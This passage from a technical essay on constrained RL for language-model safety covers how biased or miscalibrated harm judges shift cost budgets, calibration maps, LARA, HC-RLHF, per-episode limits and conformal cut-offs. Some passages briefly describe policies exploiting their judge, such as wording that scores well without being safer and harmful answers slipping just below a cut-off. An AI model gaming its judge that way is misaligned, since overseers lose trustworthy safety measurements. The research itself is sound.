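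A large positive bias can make a constraint impossible to satisfy, as it does for refusals. On labelled answers to harmless training prompts, the open readout gave an average refusal probability of 0.18, while the true rate was 0.02. The bias is therefore +0.16, and the target is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. A negative refusal rate is impossible, so the multiplier should rise until it reaches its cap.

In the experiment, the multiplier reached 2.8 after 80 steps and was still climbing. An average of 0.18 exceeds the budget by 0.08, which raises the multiplier by 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over the run. At that rate, reaching the cap of 10 would have taken about 250 steps. The run therefore agrees with the prediction but ended too early to show the final state.

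The policy almost never refused harmless requests, but training kept increasing the pressure on it to stop refusing them. Since the same network handles harmful requests, this pressure also worked against the harm budget. Across three random seeds, an average of 11.9% of test answers were harmful, compared with 13.1% when Han trained without any budget. The same thing happened to a larger, 8-billion-parameter policy that already met the budget. Because of the judge's error, the uncalibrated constraint raised that policy's harm rate from 3.7% to 4.7%.

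The judge's bias at the end of training is what matters. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that this bias can change with the harm rate even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others has no bias when half of all answers are harmful, but a bias of +0.09 once training has reduced the harm rate to 5%. A developer who checked only the starting policy would miss this. The open readout's bias on harm also changed during training, from −0.24 early on to only −0.02 when measured over the whole run. Its bias on refusals stayed between +0.14 and +0.18 in every quarter of the run.

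Whether a bias matters depends on its size relative to the budget. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the image model's score enters the multiplier update with a weight of only 0.01, and the budget is 25 units of collision cost. By the same arithmetic, the score tightened the budget by about 0.001 units, which made no practical difference. Han's scorers supply the entire cost, so all of their bias enters the constraint.

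### Good ranking, wrong level

Jev's bias was small in this experiment, at −0.03 on harm and +0.06 on refusals, but a developer can't assume it will be small on another task. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 44 benchmarks of failures such as deception, privacy violations and compliance with harmful requests. On a typical benchmark, Jev gave a failure a higher probability than a non-failure about 90% of the time. But its average probability differed from the true failure rate by a median of 0.125, which is more than Han's entire budget.

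*Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that this was nearly true when they pooled the benchmarks, because errors in opposite directions cancelled, but not within a typical benchmark. A budget usually applies to one kind of failure, so the results within each benchmark are more relevant than the pooled result. Guo and colleagues also tried a standard label-free correction for differing failure rates, but it made Jev's verdicts worse.

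The open readout has the same weakness. Li and Wagle report that its average calibration error was only 0.057 on a public test of decision models, but it overstated refusals by 0.16 on Han's prompts.

### Changing the level without changing the order

To test the proposition, Han raised Jev's probabilities to a power before applying the constraint. This keeps their order, so any test of ranking gives the same result.

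| Original probability | Power 0.3 | Power 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Raising the probabilities to the power 0.3 makes the policy look far more harmful than it is, and raising them to the power 3 makes it look nearly harmless. The base reward still used the original probabilities. In the results below, the multipliers come from one run and the harm rates are averages over three runs. The next part explains the map used in the calibrated row.

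| Scores used in the constraint | Average harm score | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier | Harmful test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.3 | 0.46 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 1.42 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Power 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.2% |

With inflated scores, both multipliers rose to the cap in all three runs. With deflated scores, both ended at zero in all three, and the policy was no safer than one trained without a budget (11.0%). The proposition predicts both outcomes.

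Inflated scores could be a bigger problem than this result suggests. The policy was slightly safer than with the original scores and refused only 5% of harmless requests, but the cap of 10, not the budget, determined where it ended up. Both penalties were at their maximum, one against harmful help and the other against refusals, so they partly offset each other. If only the harm score had been too high, which Han did not test, the policy might have refused much more.

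A developer also can't count on a deliberately harsh judge as a safety margin. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports more violations in simulated robots when the algorithm added a constant of 5 to its cost estimates than when it added 3.

The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the score level. Han used the transformed scores in the penalty as well as in the multiplier update, and raising scores to a power changes the gaps between them, which GRPO responds to. This could have affected the harm rate with inflated scores, but it can't explain the failure with deflated scores, because a multiplier of zero removes the penalty whatever the gaps are.

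### Calibrating the constraint but not the reward

Han corrects the bias with an isotonic map, the same kind of order-preserving calibration that Landesberg and Narayan used. Fitting the map on about 200 labelled answers per question reduced the open readout's bias to roughly 0.01 on held-out answers.

The labelled answers came from all stages of a training run without a budget. The bias on harm changes as the policy improves, so a map fitted only to the untrained policy's answers would suit a level of harm that the policy would soon move away from. A constrained run produces somewhat different answers from an unconstrained one, so Han checked the map by labelling every training answer from one calibrated run. From step 20 onwards, the mapped averages stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates.

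That check also shows that the run had not settled. Over its last 20 steps, only 3.2% of answers to harmful prompts were harmful. The mapped average was then at most about 0.06, below the budget of 0.10, so the multiplier should still have been falling when training stopped. A longer run might have made the policy somewhat less safe.

The map applies to the penalty and the multiplier update, while the base reward keeps the raw probability. On a harmful prompt, the full reward is:

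$$r = (1 - p_h) - \lambda_h\,c(p_h)$$

Here c is the map. It is flat over some ranges, so some answers with different raw scores get the same value. GRPO can still distinguish these answers because the base reward includes the raw score.

When Han put the map into Jev's base reward as well, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0%. With a smooth map on the open readout, harm rose from 7.6% to 8.7%. A smooth map has no flat stretches, so lost distinctions can't fully explain the increase. Both increases are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the case for keeping raw scores in the reward depends more on the argument than on these runs.

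Calibration did not make every level more accurate. On held-out labelled answers, the mapped Jev scores for harm averaged 0.25, while the labelled rate was 0.21. By the proposition, this bias of +0.04 turns a budget of 0.10 into a target harm rate of 6%, while Jev's original bias of −0.03 gives a target of 13%. The stricter effective budget may therefore account for much of the drop in harm from 7.5% to 5.8%.

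The open readout is a better test of the remedy because its refusal bias was large. Han also tried repairs that need no map, and the table shows one run of each.

| Change to the constraint | Harmful test answers |
|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 12.7% |
| Fixed harm multiplier of 2, no refusal penalty | 9.7% |
| Refusal budget raised from 0.10 to 0.26 | 9.5% |
| No refusal budget | 9.0% |
| Map on harm only | 8.7% |
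| Map on refusals only | 8.1% |
| Map on both | 7.1% |

Raising the refusal budget by 0.16 has the same effect on the multiplier update as subtracting the bias of 0.16 from every score. Raising the budget brought the refusal multiplier back to zero and removed more than half of the gap between raw and fully calibrated scores. The rows for the higher refusal budget, no refusal budget and the map on refusals should describe almost the same training run, since the refusal penalty has little or no effect in each. Their results still range from 8.1% to 9.5%, which gives an idea of how much chance affects a single run.

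Averages over three seeds are more reliable. Harm averaged 11.9% with raw scores, 9.1% without the refusal budget, and 6.1% with both maps. About half of the improvement came from removing the mistaken pressure against refusals, and the rest from correcting the harm scores.

A map can correct the level only if the scores contain enough information. The open readout's scores did, because they ranked harmful answers above others 84% to 90% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected averages can become much less reliable as the judge gets worse. For the standard correction of pass-or-fail verdicts, the variance grows with 1/J², where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.20 has half the J of one with rates of 0.90 and 0.10, so its variance is about four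 times as large.

### The main result and four normalizations

Han's main comparison uses the open readout and averages results over three seeds. The runs with budgets standardize reward and cost separately, as Girgis and colleagues do.

| Training | Harmful test answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, calibrated scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

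The calibrated policy gave fewer harmful answers than the other two in every seed. The refusal figures are less certain because they come from only 100 requests, so an observed rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. On a larger set of 400 harmless requests, calibrated policies refused at most 2%. Their scores on a general test of image understanding did not change noticeably.

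A system prompt that told the untrained policy to decline harmful requests reduced harm nearly as much, to 5.0%, but the policy then refused 25% of the 100 harmless requests. Constrained training therefore improves on a prompt by avoiding needless refusals.

Calibration helps only if the multiplier reaches the policy, and standard GRPO cancels the harm multiplier when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Han compared four normalizations with the open readout, in one run each:

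| Normalization | No budget | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 8.0% | not tested | 10.6% |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Do not divide | 13.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Standardize reward and cost separately | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% |

With the usual division by each group's standard deviation, the harm multiplier rose to 3.2–4.7 in three calibrated runs, but the policies were no safer than those trained without a budget. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation also weakens the constraint. A higher harm multiplier increases that standard deviation, which mainly shrinks the training signal from harmless prompts and does little to strengthen the signal from harmful ones.

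The choice of baseline affects how large the benefit looks. Without division, calibrated budgets reduced harm by 6.2 percentage points compared with no budget. But standard GRPO reached 8.0% harm without a budget, simply because dividing makes the training signal larger. Over three seeds, the calibrated policy without division still did better than standard GRPO (6.1% harm versus 8.9%) and stayed closer to its starting point. Separate standardization reached 4.8% but moved the policy about twice as far.

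### Prompts that played no part in training

Harm fell most on prompts that hide the harmful request in the image, from 10.1% under standard GRPO to 5.1%. The scorer had no access to the images, but answers that comply with a hidden request usually state what it was. In one unconstrained run, 32 of 59 harmful answers to such prompts named the activity in their first sentences.

On HADES, a set of attacks with specially optimized images, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, a large improvement on unfamiliar prompts but still above 10%. The budget limits the average harm score on the training prompts and does not guarantee a limit on other prompts. Harm can also be lower outside training. On the main test set, a policy trained with Jev and no budget gave harmful answers to only 12.2% of prompts, although its average harm score in training was 0.23, because Han had chosen training prompts on which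 the policy often failed. An operator who wants at most 10% harmful answers in use therefore can't simply set the budget to 0.10.

### Tighter budgets and fixed weights

Han varied the harm budget with Jev's unmodified scores, in one run per setting:

| Harm budget | Average harm score at the end | Multiplier at the end | Harmful test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0 | 12.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 12.0% |
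| 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 3.78 | 6.5% |

With the loosest budget, the multiplier rose to 0.98, returned to zero by step 53 and stayed there, so the policy ended up like one trained without a budget. With the tightest budget, the average score was still far above 0.05 when training stopped, and the multiplier was still rising. The multiplier settled when Han extended the run to 120 steps.

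A tighter budget reduced harm in these runs, and needless refusals stayed between 2% and 4%. However, tightening the budget from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered the harm rate by only 1.1 points. With a budget of 0.10, the harm rate across three seeds was 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%, and the last is barely below the 10.0% measured without a budget. Measuring how much safety the tighter budget adds would take several runs at each setting.

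To compare the budget with a fixed weight, Han trained a new policy with the weight fixed at 2, the multiplier's peak in the run with a budget of 0.10. The new policy's harm rate was 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the original run's 7.6%. With the weight fixed at 1.42, the multiplier's final value, the harm rate was 12.0%. Han concludes that a weight that works can be found only from the multiplier's path. Because results differ between seeds, a single run at each weight is weak evidence for such a sharp change between 1.42 and 2.

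A weight that works for one scorer may also be wrong for another. With Jev, the fixed weight of 2 was about as good as the budget, but with the open readout it gave 9.7%, against 7.1% for calibrated budgets. A budget can carry over between scorers if both scorers have the right level.

### Whose judgment the map reproduces

Qwen3.8-Max produced the labels used to fit the maps and also evaluated the results. This could favour calibrated policies, because their constraint is fitted to the evaluator's own labels. Han therefore fitted another map to labels from Llama 3.3 70B. Without division, the resulting policies gave 6.6% harmful answers over three seeds, close to the 6.1% with the original map and far below the 11.9% with raw scores. The advantage does not depend on using the same judge for labelling and evaluation.

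One person also labelled 200 answers without knowing the judges' verdicts. This annotator saw the images, while Qwen3.8-Max read only the text. Their labels agreed well. With the sample weighted to represent all the answers, the annotator considered 11.2% harmful and Qwen3.8-Max 9.9%. This small bias in Qwen3.8-Max's labels would carry over to a map fitted to them. If the gap were the same on training answers, a budget of 0.10 would allow about 11% harmful answers by the annotator's standard.

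Han estimated harm rates of 13.6% for the raw open readout and 8.2% for the calibrated one in the runs without division. These estimates combine the annotator's 200 labels with the judges' verdicts, so they are not direct human counts for each policy. With a single annotator, the audit also can't measure how much people would disagree about what counts as harmful.

Qwen3-VL-Plus, a judge that did see the images, ranked the policies in the same order but reported much higher rates of harm. It labelled 20.8% of the raw policy's answers and 12.6% of the calibrated policy's answers harmful, compared with 12.7% and 7.1% for Qwen3.8-Max. The annotator agreed with only about half of Qwen3-VL-Plus's harmful labels, so this judge was probably too strict. If Han had fitted the map to its labels, the budget of 0.10 would have been much harder to meet. What a calibrated budget means depends on the labels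 used to fit the map, so developers need to choose the labeller as carefully as the limit.

Han repeated the central comparison on a different type of graphics processor and with a higher learning rate, and the result held. But all the evidence that calibration helps comes from a 2-billion-parameter policy, mostly in runs of 80 steps. The larger policy already met the budget, so testing it could show only that a calibrated constraint does no damage.

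### Ratings from 1 to 10

Most prompted judges return ratings, and Han tested only probabilities, but the proof doesn't need probabilities. It uses the fact that the multiplier stops moving when the judge's average equals the budget, and it defines bias as the judge's average minus the true average. For ratings, the true average can be the average rating that trusted people would give the same answers.

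Suppose the harm budget is 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the judge rates answers one point too harshly on average, the multiplier settles when the average human rating is 1.8. If the judge is two points too harsh, the average human rating would have to be 0.8, which is below the scale's minimum, so the multiplier rises to its cap even if every answer is harmless.

A limit on the average rating does not mean the same thing as a limit on the true rate of harmful answers. If the true rate is 6%, an operator knows how many answers give harmful help, but an average rating of 1.8 could come from many mildly harmful answers or a few severely harmful ones. Horton and Tennant (2011), in *Patient Reported Outcomes*, warn that medical researchers risk drawing wrong conclusions when they average ordinal questionnaire scores.

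The bias is also less well defined for ordinal ratings than for probabilities. The average of a set of probabilities should match how often the event happens, so raising them to a power distorts them. Ordinal ratings have no such frequency to match. Suppose the judge rates two answers 4 and 4, and people rate them 2 and 6. Both averages are 4, so the bias is zero. Squaring all the ratings keeps their order, but the judge's average becomes 16 and people's becomes 20, so the judge now appears too lenient. The proposition holds on both scales but gives a different target on each.

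A developer can avoid this by replacing each rating with a probability of harm. People label a sample of answers at each rating as harmful or not, and the share they label harmful becomes the probability for that rating. The budget then limits the rate of harmful answers again, and the proposition applies as it does in Han's experiment. The base reward can still use the original ratings.

Li and Wagle's method is a finer alternative because it treats a rating as a choice between ordered options and returns a probability for each. Adding the probabilities of all ratings at or above a cut-off gives a probability of failure, which a developer can calibrate with the same kind of map. The calibration would still need labels from several stages of training.

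## LARA and related tests: how much the chosen limit matters

A developer with a well-calibrated judge still has to choose the budget. In Han's sweep, halving the harm budget from 0.10 to 0.05 changed the harm rate only slightly, but in other settings halving the budget removes most of the reward. The multiplier helps distinguish these cases because, at the optimum, it equals the rate at which reward rises as the developer loosens the budget.

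### The price of a limit

In the earlier example of two answers to a question about a medicine, the full answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 6, and the cautious one has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2. With a budget of 2.8, the best policy gives the full answer 20% of the time, for an average reward of 5.6. With a budget of 2.9, it can give the full answer 22.5% of the time, and the average reward rises to 5.675. The average reward therefore rises by 0.75 per point of budget, which is also the value of λ at which the two answers have equal net scores.

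In general, let V(d) be the highest average reward that any policy can earn within a budget of d, and let λ* be the multiplier at the optimum. Then:

$$\frac{dV}{dd} = \lambda^*$$

This holds because d enters the Lagrangian only through the term λd. Changing d also changes the best policy and multiplier, but small changes in these have no first-order effect on the Lagrangian's value at the optimum.

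Each time the cost limit is tightened by the same amount, the best policy loses at least as much reward as it did the time before. It first changes its answers on prompts where a safer answer is nearly as useful, and a tighter limit forces it to make changes that lose more reward. Beyond some point no policy can meet the limit, and the loss from each further tightening often rises steeply just before that point. An error of the same size in the limit can therefore sacrifice almost no reward in one range of limits and most of it in another.

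The result requires that the policy be free to mix answers in any proportion, but a neural network can represent only some mixtures and may stop at a local optimum. It also requires that some policy have an average cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). In the example, a budget of exactly 2 fails this condition because the only policy that complies is to always give the cautious answer. Any λ of 0.75 or more leads to that policy, so the multiplier no longer gives a single rate for trading reward against cost.

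A multiplier from a training run can be read as points of reward per point of cost only if it has settled and applies to the raw cost. In Han's run with a budget of 0.05, the multiplier was still rising when training stopped. In Constrained GRPO, it weights a standardized cost, so its value isn't in those units.

### Choosing among twenty answers

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the same trade-off without changing the model's weights. In the simplest version of its method, LARA, the model writes 20 answers to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. The researchers find λ beforehand from 20 sampled answers to each of 2,000 prompts.

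The theory describes a policy that reweights the original model's answers:

$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta}$$

Here π_0 and π_λ are an answer's probabilities before and after the reweighting, R and C are its reward and cost, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The price is therefore in units of reward minus that penalty. As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate that depends on how much the costs still vary:

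$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{d\lambda} = -\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C)}{\beta}$$

The variance is taken over answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Because the cost only falls as λ rises, a binary search can find the λ that meets the limit. The formula also shows why λ climbs near infeasibility. Once the policy nearly always picks the least harmful answer available, the remaining costs vary little, so λ has to rise a lot for a small further reduction.

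The sweep for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, shows this. The last column is inferred from the multipliers. Since λ is the slope of V, the loss from moving between two limits is at least the gap between them times the lower multiplier and at most the gap times the higher one.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached | Approximate loss since the previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
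| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 | none |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 | up to 0.03 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 | 0.15 to 0.42 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 | 0.42 to 4.34 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | | |

A limit of −3.00 has no effect, because the answers chosen for reward alone already have an average cost of −3.503. At −4.00, one point of cost counts as much as 0.6 points of reward. At −4.50, it counts as much as 17 points, so reward hardly affects the choice. A limit of −5.00 can't be met, because even the least harmful of the 20 answers has an average cost above that. A larger sample or a safer model might meet it.

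Most of the averages are about 0.13 below the limit, partly because LARA uses a deliberately high estimate of λ. The researchers recalculate λ on 10,000 resamples of the calibration data and take the 97.5th percentile. The losses in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high, but this doesn't change the pattern.

A biased judge has the same effect as a wrong limit, because the constraint enforces the limit minus the judge's mean bias. Suppose the judge scores answers 0.25 points too harshly. With a limit of −3.75, the policy has to meet −4.00 on the correct scale and loses at most about 0.15 points. With a limit of −4.25, it has to meet −4.50 and could lose more than 4 points. A developer who sets a limit in the steep region therefore needs a much more accurate judge.

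Guessing the multiplier instead of the limit doesn't avoid the problem. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that one earlier guarantee depends on the gap between the multiplier used and the best one, which can be unbounded. In LARA's sweep, the best multiplier grew tenfold when the limit moved by a quarter of a point.

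### Why one model got −4 and another 0.8

LARA uses a limit of −4 for the Llama model and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers say the Llama model already had a low average cost before any penalty, so a stricter limit was appropriate, while the Qwen model needed a more permissive one. The sweep supports −4 as a practical choice for Llama, because that limit affects the answers without reaching the steep region.

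This result doesn't show that −4 is safe enough. Both limits reflect what each model could achieve, not how much harm an operator would accept. On the Safe RLHF cost scale, zero is meant to separate safe from harmful answers, but this cost model learned only from comparisons between answers, so its zero has no such meaning. An operator can't tell from either limit how many harmful answers to expect.

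The measured effect of the penalty depends on the evaluation. Under separate reward and cost models, the chosen λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights, although full Safe RLHF training did better. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, were nearly the same with no penalty, the chosen penalty and a much larger one.

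*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so the judge may have been rating overall quality both times. That is plausible, but lowering the average cost from −3.5 to −4.1 may also have made little difference that a reader would notice. Human labels on the selected answers would help settle the question.

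### One limit for six robot tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows how differently tasks respond to the same cost limit. Simulated robots incur a cost of 1 for each collision, or for each step above a speed limit, and each task normally has its own limit on the total cost per episode. In an additional test, every task had a limit of 20. The table shows the results for the agent trained with the true costs.

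| Task | Usual limit | Return | Return with a limit of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d (walking) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Goal (reaching a target) | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 | none |
| Push (moving a box) | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button (pressing the right button) | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

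Quadrupling the limit on the three movement tasks raised returns only a little, and the increase for Walker2d is well within the variation between runs. Halving the limit on the button task removed most of the return. Some return remained, although Li and colleagues describe the returns on the last two tasks as near zero.

They conclude that limits should vary with the difficulty of the task. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, since a test can't distinguish them if every agent passes easily or none can do the task. Difficulty is a weaker reason for changing a safety requirement, because a collision doesn't become more acceptable when it is harder to avoid. If a task is nearly impossible within the acceptable limit, the developer may have to improve the robot or not deploy it.

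### Stopping where a score loses its meaning

A developer can also choose a limit by finding where the score stops being a good measure. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this for rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question.

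As training raised either score, the quality of the replies improved at first and then declined. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. They measured quality by averaging several other automatic text metrics, which stood in for human ratings. The two scores were correlated, so the best combination of them differed from the two turning points found separately.

The most successful method required each score to reach its proxy point and stay there. The multipliers could become negative, so training could lower a score that had passed its proxy point. The policy stayed as close to the original model as those targets allowed. This method gave better replies than a fixed weighting of the two rewards, even though the researchers had tuned the weights over the same number of runs.

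Lowering both targets by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Raising both by 10% led training to push the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality was worse. Targets that ignored the correlation between the rewards also did worse than targets set jointly.

This gives a developer a better basis for choosing a limit than a model's starting cost, but it requires repeated access to a trusted measure of quality. Finding the targets took ten training runs. Adjusting them during a single run also worked, though Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer. The experiment covers one small model and one type of conversation.

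A harm score could have a similar turning point, below which further reductions come from wording that the judge rates favorably rather than from safer answers. An ordinary cost limit doesn't address this because it sets no lower bound on the score.

### A limit that holds with a stated probability

Even with a sensible limit, a policy can appear to comply by luck, because its average cost is measured on a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* sets a maximum probability of returning a model that exceeds the limit. The method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the constraint applies to the average cost plus a margin based on the spread of the costs, which makes the model more likely to pass the final test.

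The test then computes an upper bound on the true average from m held-out answers:

$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here C̄ is the average cost of those answers, s is the standard deviation of those costs, δ is the accepted probability of error, and t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution. If U is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

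Suppose the limit is 0, δ is 10%, and the held-out answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 answers the upper bound is about −0.10, so the model passes. With 1,000 answers it is about +0.11, and the same model fails because the evidence is too weak.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a δ of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the limit. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, so this result barely supports the guarantee. Every model also passed the test, so the trials include no example of the test rejecting a bad model.

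The researchers also varied the limit, with one run per setting. On a large held-out set, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF met only the first three. These numbers can't be compared directly with LARA's −5.00 because the two projects trained separate cost models.

The stricter method didn't appear to be less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's for helpfulness 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30% of the time. In theory, a tighter constraint can never raise the best achievable reward, so the Safe RLHF policy was probably not at its optimum. For trained networks, the theoretical loss in reward from tightening a limit is only a rough guide to the actual change.

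The "high-confidence safety" guarantee is narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns only an average and assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Repeated attempts also weaken it. If each test has a 10% error rate, and a developer tests ten unsafe models on fresh data and keeps any that pass, the chance of keeping at least one can be as high as 65%.

Most importantly, the bound applies to the cost model's scores. HC-RLHF trains this model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. The test can therefore certify that the average score is below zero even though no one has established what a score of zero means.

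The robot experiments show how large such an error can be, because their true costs are known. Li and colleagues trained a cost model with the Safe RLHF loss, including the labels, and then trained a policy to keep its learned cost at or below zero. On the Goal task, the learned cost settled at 0.12, almost exactly at the limit, but the true cost was 27.0, against a true limit of 20. On the Push and Button tasks, the true costs exceeded the limit by 20% and 27%.

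The cost model had classified 85% of the Goal episodes correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The researchers attribute it to a few episodes with very high true costs, which the learned scale compresses. A confidence bound on this learned cost would have been precise but wrong about the true cost. To fix the problem, the researchers changed the loss so that unsafe episodes must score well above zero. The true cost on the Goal task was still 27.5 with a margin of 0.1, but it fell to 18.5 with a margin of 1 and 16.5 with a margin of 2. The margin is therefore another number the developer has to choose.

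Wei and colleagues' method learns preferences from comparisons, without a separate cost model. Their bound on how far the policy can exceed its limit includes the error in learning those preferences.

### Limits on single episodes

An average also doesn't show how violations are distributed across episodes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, the agent must not kill harmless animals, although they are an easy source of food. An agent without this rule killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of episodes and earned an average return of 37.1.

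The researchers compared a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian limit on the average number of kills, and an objective that applies to each episode separately. The third method scores an episode with return R and v kills as:

$$u = \sigma\bigl(12\,(1.5 - v)\bigr)\,R - v$$

σ is again the logistic function. With one kill, the agent keeps 99.8% of its return, minus a penalty of 1. With two kills, it keeps about 0.2%. Good behaviour in other episodes can't compensate for this, because the formula applies to each episode before averaging.

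| Training | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective for each episode, one kill tolerated | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 kills | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

In a plot of average return against average violations, all the methods lie on about the same curve. The differences appear only when the researchers count episodes. They also gave a fixed-penalty agent the same running totals that the per-episode agent could see, but this did not reproduce the result, so the objective seems to be responsible.

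The per-episode limit has only a small advantage over the average limit on this task. An average of 0.5 kills per episode would have allowed two kills in up to a quarter of episodes, but the actual share was 1.3%. The gap was much larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could harvest. The per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. However, the researchers matched these agents by return, not by limit, and one training run on this task collapsed.

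Singh and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on whether violations can offset one another. An average suits electricity use, since a saving today makes up for an excess tomorrow, but it doesn't suit animal deaths, since sparing animals in one episode doesn't make up for killing one in another. For a chatbot, an episode might be a conversation, and a developer could limit the share of conversations that contain more than one harmful answer.

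Here too, the counts depend on the accuracy of the detector, a program that compares the game before and after each step. It misses a kill if a new creature appears in the same slot during that step. In a third task, it counts killing any hostile creature more than five tiles away as unprovoked, even an archer that is already shooting. An agent can therefore meet its limit even when the rule misclassifies its kills.

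### A cut-off that controls the error rate

After training, a developer can screen answers with the judge and withhold those that score too high. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing the cut-off. It needs a sample of labelled answers and a risk limit α. Setting α to 5%, for example, means that at most 5% of all outputs should be harmful answers that get through.

Let n be the number of labelled answers and s_i the judge's harm score for answer i. An answer passes if its score is below the cut-off t. The method picks the highest t that satisfies:

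$$\frac{1 + \#\{\,i : \text{answer } i \text{ is harmful and } s_i < t\,\}}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha$$

With 200 labelled answers and a risk of 5%, the cut-off can let through at most 9 harmful ones, because (9 + 1) / (200 + 1) is just under 5%. With fewer than 19 labelled answers, no cut-off satisfies the formula, and the developer has to withhold every answer.

The added 1 stands for the next answer, whose label is unknown. Suppose someone knew all n + 1 labels and chose the highest cut-off at which harmful answers that get through make up at most a share α of all n + 1 answers. If every answer is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new answer is harmful and gets through is at most α. The actual rule assumes that the new answer is harmful, so its cut-off is at least as strict.

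This approach tolerates many of the errors that distort a budget. If a judge scores every answer two points too high, the calibrated cut-off also moves up by two points, and the same answers pass. The judge's ranking still matters, because it determines how many good answers the system withholds. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful, and the limit allows 5% of all answers to be both harmful and released. To meet that limit, the system would need to withhold 15% of answers with a perfect judge, but 75% with a judge that scored at random.

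The guarantee applies to the rate of harm as labelled, which can differ from the true rate. If the labellers miss a fifth of the harmful answers that get through, and make no other mistakes, a labelled rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 6.25%. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so one unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that lets through more than 5%. HC-RLHF's probability statement addresses this kind of error.

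The method also requires the labelled answers and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random sample from the same model, judge and stream of prompts meets this requirement. A new judge version or a change in what users ask violates it. So does further training against the judge, because each update changes the answers and can favour harmful ones that score just below the cut-off. A developer can use conformal risk control on a fixed model, but needs newly labelled answers after each round of training.

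## Jev-as-a-Reward: when the trained model adapts to its judge

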